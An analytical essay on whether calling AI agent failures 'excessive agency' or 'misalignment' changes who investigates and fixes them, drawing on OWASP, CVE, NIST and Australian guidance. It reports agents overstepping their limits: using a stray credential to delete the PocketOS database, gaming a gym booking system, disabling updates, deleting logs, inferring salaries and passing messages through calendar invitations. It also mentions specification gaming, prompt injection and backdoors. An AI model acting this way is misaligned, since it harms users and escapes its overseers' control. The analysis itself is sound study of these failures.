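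## Whether the label changes how failures are recorded and fixed

When a company finds that its agent has used a stray credential, someone records the cause in a report. If they call it excessive permissions, the work goes to whoever manages access. If they call it misalignment, someone has to test the model and perhaps ask its developer to change it. People who agree on all the facts of the incident can still disagree about whether the label matters.

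### What a shared name gets done

Using a familiar security term for a problem makes someone responsible for fixing it. Most large companies already have people who review access, auditors who check their work and a budget for both, but far fewer have anyone assigned to find out what a model tends to do. Once OWASP calls an unneeded delete function a vulnerability, the staff who already handle vulnerabilities have to fix it.

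Dave Hayes of FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that a developer working from the 2026 list should focus less on hardening a model's inputs and more on limiting what its agents can reach. According to Invicti, the new edition also has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine outside frameworks, including two from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A compliance team can use the appendix to connect an agent's unneeded permission to rules the company already follows, which makes it easier to get approval for limiting the agent's access. None of this shows that companies using the term have fewer incidents.

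The label may also lead people to end an investigation too early. Investigators who follow OWASP's definition look for excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. Once the company revokes the excess permission, the vulnerability no longer exists and the security team can close its ticket. But if the model went looking for the credential, it may do the same at another company, and nobody at the first company had a reason to warn the model's developer.

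OWASP's guidance on agents also asks companies to monitor behaviour, but a team with a long queue of tickets will tend to treat a finding with a clear fix as finished.

### How OWASP combined votes with incidents

A high rank on the list draws more attention to a risk, so it matters how OWASP sets the ranks. Practitioners voted on the 2026 edition, as they had on earlier ones, but for the first time the project also compared their vote with records of what had gone wrong. ReversingLabs reports that the 7,714 records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and that the project built classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail.

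The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project's leaders said that the list is a consensus product, and that one noisy year of data should not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They thought a quarter was enough to move an entry when the vote and the incident data differed widely.

The invented example below shows how this can happen. Each risk has a score out of 100 from the vote and another from the incidents. The combined score is 0.75 times the vote score plus 0.25 times the incident score.

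| Invented risk | Vote | Incidents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 5 | 72.5 |
| B | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 52.5 |

To overtake another risk, a risk needs a lead in incidents more than three times its deficit in the practitioners' vote. C trails B by 10 points in the vote and leads by 40 in incidents, so it moves above B. A stays first despite almost no recorded incidents, because the voters were nearly unanimous about it.

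#### The "defense effect"

Prompt injection, like A, received a high vote but has few recorded incidents. OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, attributes this to a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database.

This is plausible. Good defences could keep incidents rare even if attempts were common. But incidents would also be rare if there were few attempts, and a count of incidents cannot distinguish the two explanations. Figures on blocked attempts would help, as would a comparison between companies with strong and weak defences.

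The way the classifiers sorted incidents may also have affected the counts. If a planted instruction makes an assistant leak a customer's file, the incident could count as prompt injection (the cause) or as disclosure of sensitive information (the result). If the classifiers favored results, the count for prompt injection would be lower even if nobody had defended against it.

#### Agreement on excessive agency

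For Excessive Agency, the vote was consistent with the incidents. Michael Bargury of Zenity, quoted in OWASP's announcement, called it the risk on which expert judgement and the record "agree most clearly". Bargury has ties to OWASP himself. Sotiropoulos lists him as co-lead of another OWASP project and a reviewer of the list for agents.

Accounts of the comparison also differ. Invicti repeats Bargury's point about Excessive Agency but elsewhere describes sensitive information disclosure as the only entry on which the vote and the data fully agree. Bargury and Invicti may have been comparing different things. Either way, OWASP had little reason, based on the incidents, to change the rank practitioners gave Excessive Agency, so its rise to third seems to come mainly from the vote.

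### What a vulnerability database can hold

OWASP's incident count also depends on what people report. The best-known public system, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each security flaw an identifying number so that vendors and defenders know they are discussing the same one. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) quotes the programme's definition of a vulnerability, which requires a weakness that is exploitable, is in a software, firmware, hardware or service component, and harms that component's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

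A model's tendency to use stray credentials fits this definition badly, because it may appear in one run and not the next, and it can cause harm when nobody is exploiting it. NVIDIA argues that assigning a CVE to an individual model is usually "the wrong scope", because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications around it. According to CVE Board minutes, a working group drafting rules for AI products similarly emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models.

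Researchers who study the CVE database tend to adopt its assumptions. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorted entries from 2021 to 2025 into three categories: non-AI, AI supply chain and adversarial AI. None of these obviously covers a model that did harm without an attacker or a faulty component.

Yet many ordinary cases of excessive agency would not get a CVE number either. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* excludes misconfigurations, and a token with too many permissions in one customer's account is usually a misconfiguration, with no faulty product for other people to patch. Public databases may therefore miss many of the permission errors that the OWASP entry describes best, as well as the dispositions it leaves out.

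Someone who finds a worrying disposition in an AI system may also have nowhere to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Only 17% specified which reports about AI they would accept, 44% did not mention such reports, and 39% rejected them or had no disclosure channel.

MITRE, the US non-profit that manages CVE, also keeps a catalogue of the kinds of weakness that lead to vulnerabilities, and this catalogue could more easily include dispositions. In a note on AI, MITRE says it describes most weaknesses in terms of insecure "behavior", whether that comes from design, code, configuration or data. In principle, a model's learned tendency to ignore access limits could qualify. But MITRE also acknowledges that attacks on AI are still difficult to distinguish from the underlying weaknesses.

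*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* proposes a separate term, "flaw", for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design, whether or not an attacker is involved. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a reporting system for such flaws, points out that coordination is especially hard when one flaw affects several AI systems. A flaw in a model's disposition is likely to do that, since many products can use the same model.

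#### What third place shows about misalignment

The OWASP entry covers damage from any cause, so its rise could reflect more attacks, more mistakes, more misaligned behaviour or just more agents. Suppose 1,000 agents cause 10 incidents one year and 3,000 agents cause 30 the next. Incidents under the heading have tripled, but the rate per agent is the same. The total would also be 30 whether misalignment caused two of those incidents or 20.

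The rise shows that practitioners are more worried about what agents can do, and the incident data suggest they have reason to be. That is a good argument for limiting access, but it doesn't show that models are becoming more inclined to overreach. Testing that would require comparing models with the same access and the same task, as Anthropic did in its Siren tests.

### Two records of the PocketOS deletion

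Databases of AI harms are less restrictive than CVE because they record an event whatever its cause. Two include the PocketOS deletion, but their summaries emphasise different details. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, which lists incidents involving that service, mentions the agent's use of a "broadly scoped API token". The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision" to delete the database. An AI system wrote this summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat such entries as its official view.

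Both descriptions are accurate, but they suggest different next steps. The table shows what each could lead to if an investigator adopted it as the finding.

| | Configuration finding | Misalignment finding |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | The token could delete storage volumes | The model took a credential from an unrelated file and made a deletion nobody requested |
| Who acts | PocketOS and Railway | Anthropic, as the model's developer |
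| Main fix | A narrower token | Training the model to stop and report the error |
| How to check it | Try a deletion with the new token | Run many similar tasks and count how often the model misuses a credential |
| What to disclose | How other customers can narrow their tokens | How often the model does this, so that other customers can plan for it |

The fixes in the left column are faster. An engineer can replace a token in minutes and confirm that the new one doesn't permit deletions, whereas retraining a model takes much longer and only makes the behaviour less likely. Until the token is replaced, an attacker who found it could use it as easily as the agent did. PocketOS should therefore narrow the token's permissions first, whatever the investigator concludes about the model.

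But the fixes in the left column protect only people who use that token or that hosting service. They don't help someone running the same model with a different credential in a different file. The fixes in the right column would help that person, but only if the model's developer hears about the incident and treats it as more than a customer's mistake.

Even the configuration fix can be mislabeled. Particle.news' *PocketOS Data Restored After AI Agent Wipe* presents the response as a shift toward least privilege, but the change in its headline is Railway's 48-hour delay before deletions become permanent. The delay makes a bad deletion reversible without reducing anyone's privileges, so a reader who took the headline as proof of narrower access would misjudge what the next agent could do.

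Anthropic's accidental break-ins are a better test of whether a second finding adds anything, because the company first found operational failures and later also found misalignment. It ran replays to study the models' conduct and learned how quickly Mythos 5 stopped heeding a reminder about scope, which repairing the network connection would not have revealed.

#### When the name changes and the advice does not

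But calling a failure "misalignment" does not always lead to work on the model. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government agency that includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, classed the incident as goal misalignment. It described the behaviour as specification gaming, in which a system achieves the literal objective in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access and have a person approve their actions. It advised businesses to check their own software for vulnerabilities. OWASP could have given almost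 the same advice under Excessive Agency.

This supports the view that the label has little practical effect. The directorate's advice depended more on its audience than on the label. It was writing for people who use agents or run websites, and they cannot retrain a model, so a different diagnosis would not have changed the advice much. The notice also left out advice for the model's developer, which was not part of that audience.

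### How government agencies divide the risks

The directorate took its diagnosis from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre published in May 2026 with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance has separate headings for privilege risks and behaviour risks, as well as for risks from design and configuration, structure, and accountability.

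Its main example of a privilege risk is a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses and inherits the power to approve payments. Under behaviour risks, an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime disables security updates because they require restarts. No attacker is involved, and the problem is how the agent pursues its objective.

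Unlike the notice about the gym, this guidance also addresses developers and advises them about the model. It recommends adversarial testing to detect specification gaming, and training in simulated environments where agents can learn the effects of their actions without doing real damage. For privileges, it recommends short-lived credentials and fresh checks before each privileged action. The separate heading here comes with a separate remedy, which suggests that the classification matters most when the reader can change the model.

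The division isn't always clear. In the first scenario under behaviour risks, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software patches to clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes them because its permissions allow this. OWASP would call that excessive permissions, and an account with narrower permissions would prevent the deletion.

The agencies use some of OWASP's vocabulary but not "excessive agency". They refer to "excessive privileges" and "scope creep", and call compromised agents in multi-agent systems "rogue agents". They define "privilege compromise", also the name of a threat in OWASP's guide for agents, as an agent gaining more access than its function needs. They recommend OWASP's material for threat modelling but warn that its 2025 list for LLM applications may miss some attacks unique to agents.

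#### NIST's three categories

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published that January, asked companies and researchers how to secure agents. It divides the new risks by the state of the model:

- Someone attacks the model, for example through prompt injection or poisoned training data.
- Someone has deliberately placed a backdoor in the model.
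- Nobody has compromised the model, but its behaviour still threatens security, for example because it pursues "misaligned objectives".

OWASP's definition disregards this difference. NIST mentions least privilege as a mitigation organisations already use, but does not mention OWASP or use the term "excessive agency". NIST also keeps the traditional security test, under which an uncompromised model matters when it threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability.

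The agencies that use different wording know OWASP's terms well enough to have borrowed "excessive agency" if they had wanted it. Sotiropoulos, who helps lead OWASP's work on agents, has represented OWASP in the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a NIST body. NIST's lead on adversarial AI sits on the expert review board for OWASP's agentic list. Both NIST and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took part in the public consultation on that list, and the NCSC also co-wrote the May guidance.

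OWASP's lists reached NIST through responses to the request for information. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* counts them among the frameworks respondents cited. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that established security principles remain relevant but need adapting for agents.

#### An incident without an intruder

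Anthropic argued in its reply to NIST that the US government's definitions leave out an agent that has not been compromised but does harm within its permissions. NIST's incident response guidance centres on events that occur "without lawful authority", and each of its seven examples begins with an attacker. An agent using access that its user granted arguably has lawful authority, even if it does something the user never wanted. Microsoft made the same objection, according to the Technology Policy Institute.

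Anthropic gave three examples, and OWASP's entry covers them to different degrees:

- A user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and emails from a particular person, meaning only those that fit both descriptions. The agent deletes everything that fits either. OWASP would call the missing confirmation step excessive autonomy.
- An agent without email access passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. An auditor could ask whether it needed to edit invitations, but it may well have.
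- An agent barred from the personnel system works out people's salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information. It had permission to read every document it used, so the entry offers little help unless someone decides that it should not have had the offer letters.

OWASP's term therefore already describes some harms that the government's definitions don't cover. It is least useful in the salary case, where the harm came from combining information that the agent was allowed to read.

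Anthropic calls these "not bugs in the conventional sense". It sells the models, so it has an interest in describing them that way, but its evidence about the missing vocabulary is easy to check. The first public draft of NIST's profile for generative AI, in April 2024, listed misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems among its risks. NIST removed that wording from the final version three months later. The profile is one of the nine frameworks in OWASP's 2026 appendix, so a compliance team that follows the appendix's reference from Excessive Agency to NIST will not find that wording.
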